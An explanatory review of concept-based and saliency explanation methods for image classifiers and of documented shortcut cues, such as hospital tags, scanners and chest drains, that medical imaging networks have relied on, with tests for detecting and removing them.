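Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, showed that a concept's direction (its CAV) depends heavily on the example images. They explained a scene-recognition ResNet18 using two labelled photo datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. For 32 concepts found in both, the CAVs from either dataset recognised the concept well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal, but the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was below 0.1.

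Two nearly perpendicular CAVs can lead to opposite conclusions. If the gradient is (1, −1), the CAV (1, 0) gives a derivative of 1 and the CAV (0, 1) gives −1. If these signs held for every image, the first CAV would have a TCAV score of 1 and the second a score of 0.

Other concept-based methods had the same problem. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on whether it used ADE20k or Pascal. For example, it labelled unit 239 a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. A simple linear explanation of the class "corn field" gave weight to "dog" only with Pascal, where dogs appear in 12% of the photographs, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k. An auditor using Pascal might have spent a long time looking for a shortcut based on dogs.

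Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. For example, one explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". This makes it doubtful that a network identifies the room by first identifying these objects.

Each of these objects was harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, so it is doubtful that a network identifies the room by first identifying them.

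They recommend example images that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible for a general explanation but a problem for an audit. If rulers often appear with melanomas in the training data, they will also do so in similar example images, and the CAV for "ruler" will again point partly towards melanoma.

Concept scores also depend on the layer where they are computed. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call two CAVs consistent if adding one in an earlier layer has the same effect as adding the other in a later layer, for every image. A single ReLU is enough to prevent this. Adding 1 to an input of 1 raises the ReLU's output from 1 to 2, but adding 1 to an input of −2 leaves the output at 0, so no fixed step after the ReLU can match both results. Scores from two layers can therefore differ even when both are calculated correctly, because the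 two CAVs do not have quite the same effect on the network.

Nicolson and colleagues describe two more ways a CAV can differ from its label. It can be entangled, meaning that it also responds to a related concept, and it can depend on position. If every example shows a hospital tag in the lower left corner, the CAV may represent "tag in the lower left corner" and give a misleading score for a hospital that puts its tags elsewhere. They recommend testing several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, and mapping where in the image a CAV responds. They applied these checks to a melanoma classifier and found that entanglement made some explanations impossible to interpret.

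### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

*ICON decomposition* attributes many of these failures to testing one concept at a time. Its method, ICON, analyses all the labelled concepts together, including the correct diagnosis as an extra concept, and calculates how much of the variation in a layer's responses each one explains.

The calculation has two stages. A technique called partial least squares looks for a weighted combination of concepts and a direction in activation space that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts what this pair explains and looks for the next pair, until a new pair would add less than 1%. ICON then divides the variance along each direction among the concepts. It starts with the concept that has the largest weight in the combination, and credits each later concept only with what the earlier ones have not already explained. The shares of all concepts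 $c_k$ and the unexplained share $\sigma^2$ add up to one:

$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

Suppose the responses along one direction depend entirely on whether a photograph shows the dark rim of a microscope lens, and lens rims have a correlation of 0.8 with timestamps. Taken separately, the rim explains 100% of the variance in the responses and the timestamp explains 64% ($0.8^2$). ICON processes the rim first, so it assigns 100% to the rim and 0% to the timestamp.

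The researchers tested this on simulated images of coloured shapes, in which they controlled what influenced what. Only 15 of the 100 concepts affected the images. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, though many were correlated with one of the 15. The table gives the typical share of importance that each method assigned to the wrong concepts in 90 small CNNs. The alternatives were linear probes, two versions of TCAV and four standard statistical measures.

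| Layer | ICON | Best of seven alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON clearly did better in the hidden layers, although it still misplaced a third of the importance in the earlier layer. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave to the irrelevant ones grew 8- to 12-fold, while the importance that ICON gave them grew by at most a fifth. The comparison somewhat favours ICON over probes and TCAV, because the researchers defined true importance as a share of variance, which ICON measures and the other two do not.

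This definition also means that a high ICON score in a hidden layer is not evidence that the network uses the concept. In the simulation, 13 concepts appeared in the images but had nothing to do with the label. They accounted for 72% to 84% of the true importance in the third layer from the end, but only 1% to 2% at the logit. To judge whether the network uses a concept, an auditor has to follow it through the layers and check whether it is still important at the prediction.

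### An artefact the classifier never learned

In the skin-image test, the researchers trained ten VGG-16 networks on photographs of skin lesions, adding an artificial lens rim to a different share of the melanoma images for each network, from 0% to 90%. They then audited all ten on the same images. The lens rim's share of the importance at the logits, among nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, rose from about 0% to 43%. Early layers encoded the rim both in a clean network and in one trained with the rim on 40% of melanomas, but only the clean network filtered it out in later layers.

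In the more demanding test, the researchers kept the clean network, which had been trained on images without lens rims, and changed the auditing set. They added the rim to more and more of the melanoma images, which raised its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the rim less than 1% in the last two layers every time, while the linear probe gave it up to 12%. The TCAV scores stayed high and fluctuated.

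The probe's result is valid as a measure of what can be read from the layer, since a layer that responds to melanoma also contains information about anything that accompanies melanoma in the auditing set. It does not show that the network learned a lens shortcut. However, a cue the network never learned can still affect its output, as the cat-and-dog experiment suggested with an unfamiliar watermark. The researchers treated the rim's true importance as zero without measuring its effect on this network's predictions.

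ICON's way of avoiding false alarms can also hide a real cue. Suppose a network's response is 0.55 times the lens rim plus 0.45 times the timestamp, and the two again have a correlation of 0.8. The network uses them almost equally, but ICON would credit the lens with 92% of the variance and the timestamp with 8%, because it assigns all the variance they share to the lens. The correct diagnosis competes with cues for variance in the same way. The published tests used strongly correlated images only for artefacts that the network had not learned. A natural next test would audit a network that relies on the lens, using images in which the lens and melanoma almost always occur together.

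Two brain-scan studies provide evidence from outside the laboratory set-up. ICON identified sex as the main influence on a network trained to recognise binge drinkers. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to guessing. For a network that estimates age, a separate statistical test supported the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age, although each had a share below 1%. The test did not support employment status, sex or household income, the three concepts that only the linear probe had ranked highly.

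### What the unexplained share can warn of

Probes and TCAV score the concepts on the auditor's list but don't show whether the list is adequate. If a network relies on a hospital tag and the list doesn't include tags, the tag's contribution may end up in the share of the variation in predictions that ICON leaves unexplained. For the age network, 30 concepts and age itself left about 22% of that variation unexplained.

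However, a large unexplained share is common. It was about 80% or more in the hidden layers of the skin networks. At the logits, it was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the one trained with lens rims, so the network with the shortcut looked better explained. This makes sense because the list included the lens rim but not legitimate skin features. A large unexplained share is a reason to keep looking, but it does not show what is missing or whether the missing part is spurious.

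These methods can also miss the influence of a concept that is on the list. Suppose a unit responds 1 to very dark and very bright X-rays and 0 to ordinary ones. If dark and bright images are equally common, the response has no linear correlation with brightness. ICON would then attribute none of the response to brightness, even though brightness determines it completely. Linear probes and CAVs have the same limitation, and unlike ICON, they have no remainder in which the missing influence could show up.

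### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models may not close the gap between the concepts that can be read from a network and those it uses. The label depends only on the listed concept values, but those values can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) describe leakage in *ConceptSMILE* as information about the label hidden in the concept values.

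Imagine a model that grades knee X-rays using a single concept, "bone spur", with values from 0 to 1. Its first part has learned to adjust the value slightly when a hospital tag is present:

| X-ray | Spur value | Logit for "severe" ($10 \times$ value $- 8$) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spur, no tag | 0.1 | −7 | Not severe |
| No spur, tag | 0.3 | −5 | Not severe |
| Spur, no tag | 0.7 | −1 | Not severe |
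| Spur, tag | 0.9 | 1 | Severe |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model detects every spur correctly, so its concept accuracy is 100%. But for patients with a spur, the tag determines the prediction, while the explanation names only the spur. Because of this leakage, a radiologist who confirmed the spur in the third row by hand, setting its value to 1, would change the prediction to "severe" without having learned anything new about the knee. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 before they reach the second part would remove this particular leak, but the second part would then need retraining.

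### Hiding the concept instead

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a network uses a concept by hiding that concept in images. For a concept such as "smiling", the program uses SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find 50 suitable photographs and the patches that show the concept. It then hides those patches and records how much the network's output changes. A concept that can be read from the network but that the network does not use should score close to zero, as long as hiding it has no side effects. But covering a mouth to hide a smile also hides any lipstick, and the method cannot test properties such as lighting that have no specific location in the image.

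In Tokas and colleagues' main evaluation, the reference scores also came from covering concepts and measuring the change in output, so the good results partly reflect this similarity. They acknowledged this and added an experiment with a planted cue. They put a coloured block, one colour per class, on between 0% and 100% of the training images and trained a separate classifier at each rate. The more a classifier relies on the block, the less it should rely on real concepts such as hair or glasses, so the average attribution of those concepts should fall. The table shows how closely the attributions followed a measure of accuracy that declines as reliance on the block grows, with 1 as the ideal score.

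| Method | Faces (CelebA) | Everyday scenes (COCO-Stuff) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Only Hide and Seek gave consistent results on both datasets. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the paper describes the accuracy measure in two ways and gives the number of rates as both 4 and 11. The test also puts TCAV at a disadvantage, because TCAV counts how often a concept's influence is positive and ignores its size. Its scores therefore need not fall as the influence weakens.

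The researchers scored only the real concepts, so this experiment did not test whether any method could identify the coloured block. Uniformly low scores might still make an auditor suspicious, as a large unexplained share might. But an auditor with only one network would not know how high the scores should be.

*ConceptSMILE* audits the programs that supply concepts. Mollapour and colleagues studied two transformer-based programs on 40 photographs of the retina. One outlines lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, and the other is a vision-language model that answers questions about them. The audit divides each photograph into about seven regions, blacks out 50 combinations of them, and fits a model that predicts how each concept's score changes. It then checks whether the important regions match the anatomy, how well the fitted model predicts the changes, whether hiding relevant evidence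 changes the score, whether repeated runs agree, and whether the explanation stays stable when something irrelevant is added to the picture.

For the last check, the researchers added a date or a hospital-service logo and measured the overlap between the old and new explanations. If each explanation has four elements and they share two, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. With the outlining program, the overlap for the optic disc was 0.96 to 0.98 after adding a date, but the overlap for blood vessels was only 0.25 to 0.43 after adding the logo. With the vision-language model, the overlap for the optic disc was lower, at roughly 0.43 to 0.67.

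An irrelevant logo can therefore change which evidence a concept score appears to depend on. Neither program makes a diagnosis, so the experiment does not show whether a logo would change a classifier's answer. High overlap is not enough either, because a program that always highlighted the same regions would score a perfect 1.

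## What have networks relied on in medical images?

A medical image contains information about the hospital, the scanner and the patient's treatment as well as the disease. All of this can help predict the diagnosis, so networks can learn spurious cues that nobody planted. In most documented cases, researchers found the cue by comparing test results or editing images, and used explanations mainly to illustrate it.

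### Pneumonia and the hospital

The hypothetical hospital tag on pneumonia X-rays has a real counterpart. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained DenseNet-121, a widely used CNN, on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They also tested it on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1% of the others.

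The AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals combined, but 0.805 for Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 for NIH alone and 0.815 for Indiana.

The combined score is higher than both of its parts because knowing the hospital helps rank X-rays from different hospitals. The AUROC is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without. In about 74% of such pairs in the combined test set, the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so knowing the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. In roughly another 24%, both came from the same hospital, and guessing would get half of those right, for a total of 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that ignored the images and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate.

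To test whether the CNN relied on this difference, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
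| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. Still, every imbalance raised the AUROC at the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana, as one would expect if the network used the hospital as a shortcut. The researchers found this pattern by comparing AUROCs, without needing an explanation method.

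A separate CNN, trained only to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Its activation maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. But covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the map's 49 regions were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. These maps explain the network that recognised hospitals, and the pneumonia detector may have used different features.

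A blog post about the same project, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, shows maps for CNNs that detect disease. For a patient with an enlarged heart, the map highlighted the heart but also the word "PORTABLE" and the side marker. Technicians use portable machines for patients too sick to leave their beds, so the label predicts illness. For one patient with signs of pneumonia in the right lung, the strongest evidence for pneumonia came from the lower edges of the image, while two of the most suspicious parts of the lung counted as evidence against it.

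Those maps suggested specific cues to test. But the NIH data did not record which X-rays were portable, so the researchers could not check how strongly portable machines were associated with each disease. The watermark experiments showed that high attributions on a label are weak evidence by themselves.

The researchers found another cue only when they looked through the X-rays themselves. A CNN correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours and distinctive text. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a network trained for this one hospital could learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

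### Hip fractures and the scanner

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) found a shortcut by changing which patients were in the test set. Its classifier detected fractures in hip X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. Similar classifiers also predicted 19 other variables from the X-rays better than chance, including the patient's age, a recent fall, and the scanner model (AUROC 1.00).

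For each of 207 X-rays with a fracture, the researchers selected a similar one without a fracture. If 80% of the fracture X-rays came from one scanner, for example, about 80% of the comparison X-rays would too, so recognising the scanner would no longer help identify fractures. They repeated the test, matching the two groups on more variables each time.

| Groups matched on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 |
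| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and hospital variables, such as the scanner | 0.52 |

When all the variables were matched, the classifier did no better than chance. It had therefore relied on these variables, or on factors closely related to them, although the test does not show how much each one contributed. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed this reliance.

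This discovery did not involve any explanation method. A saliency map would have been hard to interpret, because neither age nor the scanner necessarily corresponds to a specific region of the image.

The classifier's design made this shortcut more likely. Badgeley and colleagues used Inception-v3, a CNN trained on everyday photographs, and reduced its 2,048 features to the ten combinations that varied most among the X-rays. They then fitted a logistic regression to those ten. The scanner was the largest source of variation, so the ten combinations captured it well but may have lost subtle signs of a fracture.

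They repeated the test on a more accurate CNN by Gale and colleagues, which first located the hip joint and then classified a detailed crop of it. Its AUROC stayed at 0.99 after matching. They had fewer variables to match on, so the CNN could still have relied on an unrecorded one, but there is no sign that it used the same shortcut.

### Ink, scale bars and chest drains

Doctors often mark suspicious moles with ink. In a 2019 test of a CNN that detects melanoma, blue skin markings raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles and caused more false alarms. Cropping the markings out of the photographs raised the AUROC from 0.922 to 0.993. Plain gradient maps also highlighted the ink, but the effect on the scores is better evidence that the network relied on it. The network may have learned to associate ink with melanoma because markings were common in its melanoma training images.

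Winkler, Sies and Fink tested a CNN on skin images with superimposed scale bars. Four scale bars greatly reduced the CNN's specificity, to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the CNN classified every harmless mole as a melanoma. This shows that a scale bar can change the CNN's classification, but not that the CNN had learned to associate scale bars with melanoma, since an unfamiliar object can also change the classification.

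Chest drains are a more dangerous cue because they treat the disease the network is meant to detect. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a tube to let it out. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a CNN might learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the pneumothorax. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) cites two later studies, one led by Oakden-Rayner and the other by Jiménez-Sánchez, that showed that chest drains affect pneumothorax classification.

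Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a pneumothorax have already been treated with a chest drain. A network that detects only drains would find 80% of the cases but miss all 20 untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Testing the network at another hospital might not reveal the problem, because doctors there use drains too. The developer would have to record which X-rays show a drain and calculate the results separately for those with and without one. A saliency map could highlight the drain, but a reader might mistake the highlighted area for the pneumothorax, since both are in the chest.

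### X-rays without lungs

Matching and subgroup tests require someone to have recorded the suspected cue. Without that record, researchers can still remove the part of the image that should matter and see whether the network still works. Sourget and colleagues describe an experiment by Haynes, Johnston and Elyan, who tested COVID-19 classifiers on chest X-rays with the lungs removed. The classifiers could still tell healthy from unhealthy images, especially if they had not been pretrained on a related task. This strongly suggests a shortcut but does not identify the cue.

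Sourget and colleagues carried out a more detailed version with PadChest, a public collection of X-rays. They kept 93,203 images and studied five diagnoses: enlarged heart, pneumonia, pneumothorax, effusion (fluid around the lungs) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). They made five versions of the images:

- the whole X-ray;
- the X-ray with the lungs blacked out along their outline;
- the X-ray with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out;
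- the lungs only, cut out along their outline;
- the rectangle around the lungs only.

They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each version and tested them on all five. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the rectangle blacked out reached an AUROC of 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for effusion. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view scored 0.60 and 0.72. The rest of the image therefore contains a lot of information about the diagnosis, but a network trained on whole X-rays may not use it.

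Tests of the networks trained on whole X-rays provide more direct evidence. For all five diagnoses, these networks did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on lungs alone. They performed close to or below chance for pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis when shown only the lungs, cropped along their outline.

Some of that failure may come from the black background, since masking can distort a CNN's predictions. The networks' internal responses to whole X-rays were more similar to those for X-rays without lungs (cosine similarity of 0.90) than to those for the lungs alone (0.76). Keeping the whole rectangle around the lungs greatly improved the results, so the networks probably also used structures near the lungs.

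Good performance on images without lungs is harder to dismiss, because an unfamiliar black area would not normally help a network rank patients correctly. However, one version of the images still shows the outline of the missing lungs, which could reveal a large heart or fluid at the edge of a lung. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the blacked-out area, the AUROC for most diagnoses fell most sharply only when the mask covered most of the image. For pneumonia, it stayed above chance until the mask covered the whole image.

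A radiology resident with five years of experience also diagnosed 75 masked and unmasked X-rays. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found only two. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are removed. This suggests the networks used evidence doctors don't normally use, although the study had only one reader, who did not know the X-ray view.

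On X-rays from another collection, ChestX-ray14, the networks trained on whole images had an AUROC of 0.72 for effusion and enlarged heart, 0.62 for pneumonia, 0.59 for atelectasis and 0.56 for pneumothorax. The networks trained on images without lungs mostly scored close to 0.5, but testing them on complete X-rays put them at a disadvantage because their training images had no lungs.

The researchers used SHAP to identify the cues. For one patient with an enlarged heart, the map highlighted a pacemaker as well as the heart. Pacemakers are more common in people with heart disease but do not enlarge the heart, so the pacemaker is a plausible spurious cue that nobody had planted. However, the evidence is an example map, with no test that removes the pacemaker from the image.

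In X-rays without lungs, SHAP highlighted areas at the edges of the image, but the researchers could see nothing there to explain the prediction. They note that SHAP explains one image at a time and may miss cues such as a scanner's noise pattern. The explanations helped people identify one cue, but the larger problem found by the masking test remains mostly unexplained.

### A cue inside the right region

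Sourget and colleagues ran the same tests on Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs of the retina taken with three cameras. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

| Trained and tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Optic disc only | 0.78 |
| Rectangle around the disc only | 0.64 |
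| Photograph without the disc | 0.58 |
| Photograph without the rectangle | 0.44 |

These results look reassuring because the networks depend on the disc. SHAP also highlighted the disc, along with the boundary of the eye, whose appearance in photographs varies by camera.

A network can diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc but use the wrong feature of it. One sign of glaucoma is a cup, the hollow in the middle of the disc, that is large relative to the disc. If one disc is 2 mm across with a 1 mm cup, and another is 1.6 mm across with a 1.12 mm cup, the cup-to-disc ratios are 0.5 and 0.7, so the smaller disc is more suspicious. A network that associated large discs with glaucoma would rank the larger disc as more suspicious, and a faithful saliency map would still highlight the disc.

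To test whether mask size mattered, the researchers enlarged the masks for only the healthy photographs or only the glaucoma photographs. For networks trained on the disc alone, the smallest enlargement raised the AUROC to 1.0. For networks trained without the disc, the AUROC also rose as the blacked-out area in the glaucoma photographs grew, until most of the useful image was presumably gone.

The disc had not changed, so the masked networks responded to something other than the cup-to-disc ratio. It is less certain that this was disc size, because a larger mask also reveals a ring of surrounding retina. The networks trained on whole photographs were not trained on masked images, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about what they use. Still, neither the masking results nor the SHAP map could have ruled out reliance on disc size.

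Comparing internal responses would also have been misleading. The whole-photograph network's responses barely changed when the disc was missing (a similarity of 0.97) but changed a lot when only the disc remained (0.69). This is probably because a photograph without its disc still has most of the same pixels, so the difference doesn't show that the disc hardly matters.

### Saliency maps compared with radiologists

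Saliency maps for X-rays often look sensible if they highlight the diseased area. A 2022 benchmark used CheXpert, another public collection of chest X-rays, to measure how well seven methods do this. The methods were Grad-CAM and two related techniques (Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM), integrated gradients, LRP, occlusion and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline through the network.

Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to provide the reference. Three others independently outlined the same findings so the researchers could see how well radiologists agree. For the benchmark, the researchers measured the overlap (IoU) between the highlighted area and the reference outline, and the hit rate, which is the share of maps whose highest-scoring pixel falls inside that outline.

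Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its average overlap was 24% lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on findings that were small or had complex shapes. Its overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, but more than twice theirs for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are the most relevant to shortcuts. The network recognised these devices very well (AUROC 0.969), but Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel was on a device in only 36% of cases. Grad-CAM might therefore also fail to show a drain that a pneumothorax detector relies on. But the network could have recognised the devices partly from other signs of serious illness, in which case the map may have correctly highlighted something else.

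This ambiguity affects every comparison with a radiologist's outline, which shows where the disease is but not what the network used. The table compares a faithful map with one that always highlights the disease, whatever the network does.

| The network uses | Faithful map's overlap | Overlap of a map that always shows the disease |
|---|---|---|
| The signs of disease | High | High |
| A spurious cue in the same place | High | High |
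| A hospital tag in the corner | Low | High |

Overlap therefore does not show whether the network reasons soundly or whether the map is faithful. When overlap is low, either the network or the map could be at fault. The benchmark found better localisation when the network was more confident, but a shortcut can also make a network confident.

### Can doctors use a heatmap to catch a biased model?

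A heatmap may show that a model relied on the wrong evidence, but this may not protect patients if doctors don't act on it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

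Each participant assessed two patients without AI, six with AI predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. A randomly chosen 226 participants also saw heatmaps with the AI predictions, while the other 231 did not. For three of the six patients, the predictions came from a standard model. For the other three, the model was biased for one of the diagnoses. The study's registry entry, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists the three biases:

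- heart failure was always likely if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more;
- pneumonia was always likely if the patient was 80 or older;
- COPD was always likely if the X-ray had been processed with a particular filter.

Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
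|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they seemingly did not reduce overreliance on the model. Most of the loss came from participants accepting more false alarms.

The heatmaps should have made participants suspicious. For the pneumonia bias, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of this model's heatmaps, which highlights bones instead of the lungs. Low bone density is a sign of age, so the map correctly showed what the model used. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some participants still diagnosed it.

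The study took place online, and its participants were younger than the average clinician. Radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better. The participants also assessed one patient at a time, whereas a developer could compare hundreds of heatmaps and notice that bones were repeatedly highlighted. The result is a good reason not to rely on doctors to catch a biased model from its heatmaps, but it doesn't rule out using heatmaps to audit the model before doctors use it.

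More recent evidence on clinicians is still limited. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its predictions, and then with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, and the further rise to 88.5% with the maps was not statistically significant.

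In another of the eight studies, 118 people saw explanations based on counterfactual images, LIME or LRP. Counterfactual images did best for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts. In a survey, 97 clinicians also rated Grad-CAM highly for being understandable and trustworthy. Neither result shows whether an explanation helps doctors notice a shortcut.

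## How else can hidden cues be found and removed?

Matching patients, as in the hip-fracture study, requires a record of the suspected cue, and blacking out the lungs produces an X-ray unlike any the network saw in training. Researchers can instead use an image generator to change one thing in an image realistically, then run the network on both versions.

### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (*RoentMod*, 2026) tested whether another disease can act as a spurious cue, which is an unusual kind. Many networks score a chest X-ray for a dozen diseases at once, and patients who have one often have others. A network could therefore learn to raise its pneumonia score for anyone who looks ill.

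RoentMod edits a real X-ray to follow a short instruction, such as "right upper lobe mass". It adds random noise to a compressed version of the X-ray, then removes the noise step by step, guided by the text. More noise allows larger changes to the picture. The researchers built it without training anything new by combining RoentGen, an existing generator of chest X-rays, with the image-editing procedure of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator.

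Two readers with radiology training examined 800 edited X-rays without seeing the editing instructions. They judged 93% realistic. For six of the eight diseases, they found the requested disease in 89% (pneumonia) to 99% (hernia and lung mass) of the edits. They found emphysema in only 76% of the edits that requested it and lung nodules in only 70%, so the researchers dropped both diseases.

They then added each of the six diseases to X-rays with no reported disease and ran four networks on the original and edited versions. Two were DenseNet-121 CNNs from the public library TorchXRayVision. The other two, ElixrB and Ark+, were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many uses. To compare the networks, the researchers converted each score to a percentile among that network's scores for the whole dataset.

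In every network, adding one disease changed the scores for others. The CNN trained on several X-ray collections reacted strongly to a lung mass, an enlarged heart, an effusion or oedema (fluid in the lungs), whichever disease it was scoring. The CNN trained only on the NIH collection reacted less. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but a lung mass still raised its scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 points.

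### What else did the edit change?

These results are convincing only if each edit added the requested disease and nothing else. The readers found an enlarged heart in 92% of the X-rays edited to show oedema, which is medically reasonable because heart failure often causes both. But they also found an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the edits for each of the other diseases. The researchers discarded edits that looked unrealistic or showed an extra disease outside the eight studied. An enlarged heart was one of the eight, so the unrequested enlarged hearts stayed in the test.

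A network with no shortcut should give those X-rays a higher heart score. Cooke and colleagues report the median change, which partly guards against mistaking this response for a shortcut. If 40 of 100 edits enlarged the heart and a perfect network reacted only to those, the median change would be zero. If 92 edits enlarged the heart, the median would rise, and the perfect network would seem to use oedema as a shortcut. Pairs of unrelated conditions, such as oedema and hernia, are better evidence, because adding oedema should not affect the hernia score.

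The edits may also contain changes that people can't see. Each comparison pairs a real X-ray with one redrawn by a generator, so a network could react to traces of the generator. Redrawing the X-rays without adding a disease would be a useful control. These traces alone are unlikely to explain the networks' reactions, though, since the networks reacted more to some diseases than to others.

### Retraining on the edited images

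Cooke and colleagues also trained a new DenseNet-121 on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH collection and 136,000 synthetic ones. They used the readers' findings to label the synthetic X-rays for diseases they had not requested. For example, if 40% of the lung-mass edits showed an enlarged heart, they would label every lung-mass edit 0.4 for an enlarged heart. The table compares the AUROC of this network with that of the TorchXRayVision CNN trained only on real NIH X-rays.

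| Disease | NIH: real only | NIH: real and synthetic | PadChest: real only | PadChest: real and synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

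The improvement is large on NIH images but small, except for hernia, on images from PadChest, a Spanish collection that neither network was trained on. The comparison network was also ready-made, so other differences in training may explain part of the gain.

Retraining removed most of the unwanted reactions but caused a milder error in the opposite direction. The new network tended to underestimate a disease when another was present, because RoentMod had added only one disease at a time.

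### Auditing the features of ImageNet classifiers

RoentMod can test only cues that someone has thought to describe. People can instead check a list of the features a network uses for each class. Singla and Feizi's *Salient ImageNet* (2021) did this with online workers and produced a dataset marking core and spurious features in some of ImageNet's training images.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) defines a spurious feature as harmful if it is enough to make a classifier predict a class when the object is absent. A bird feeder in a photograph may raise a classifier's confidence that a hummingbird is present, as it might raise a person's, but the classifier should not predict a hummingbird when the photograph shows only the feeder.

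Their method starts with the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 responses. It multiplies each response by its weight for the class, so that the products and a bias add up to the logit. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these products vary most among the training images of the class. The logit of class $k$ becomes a sum of one contribution per direction and a constant:

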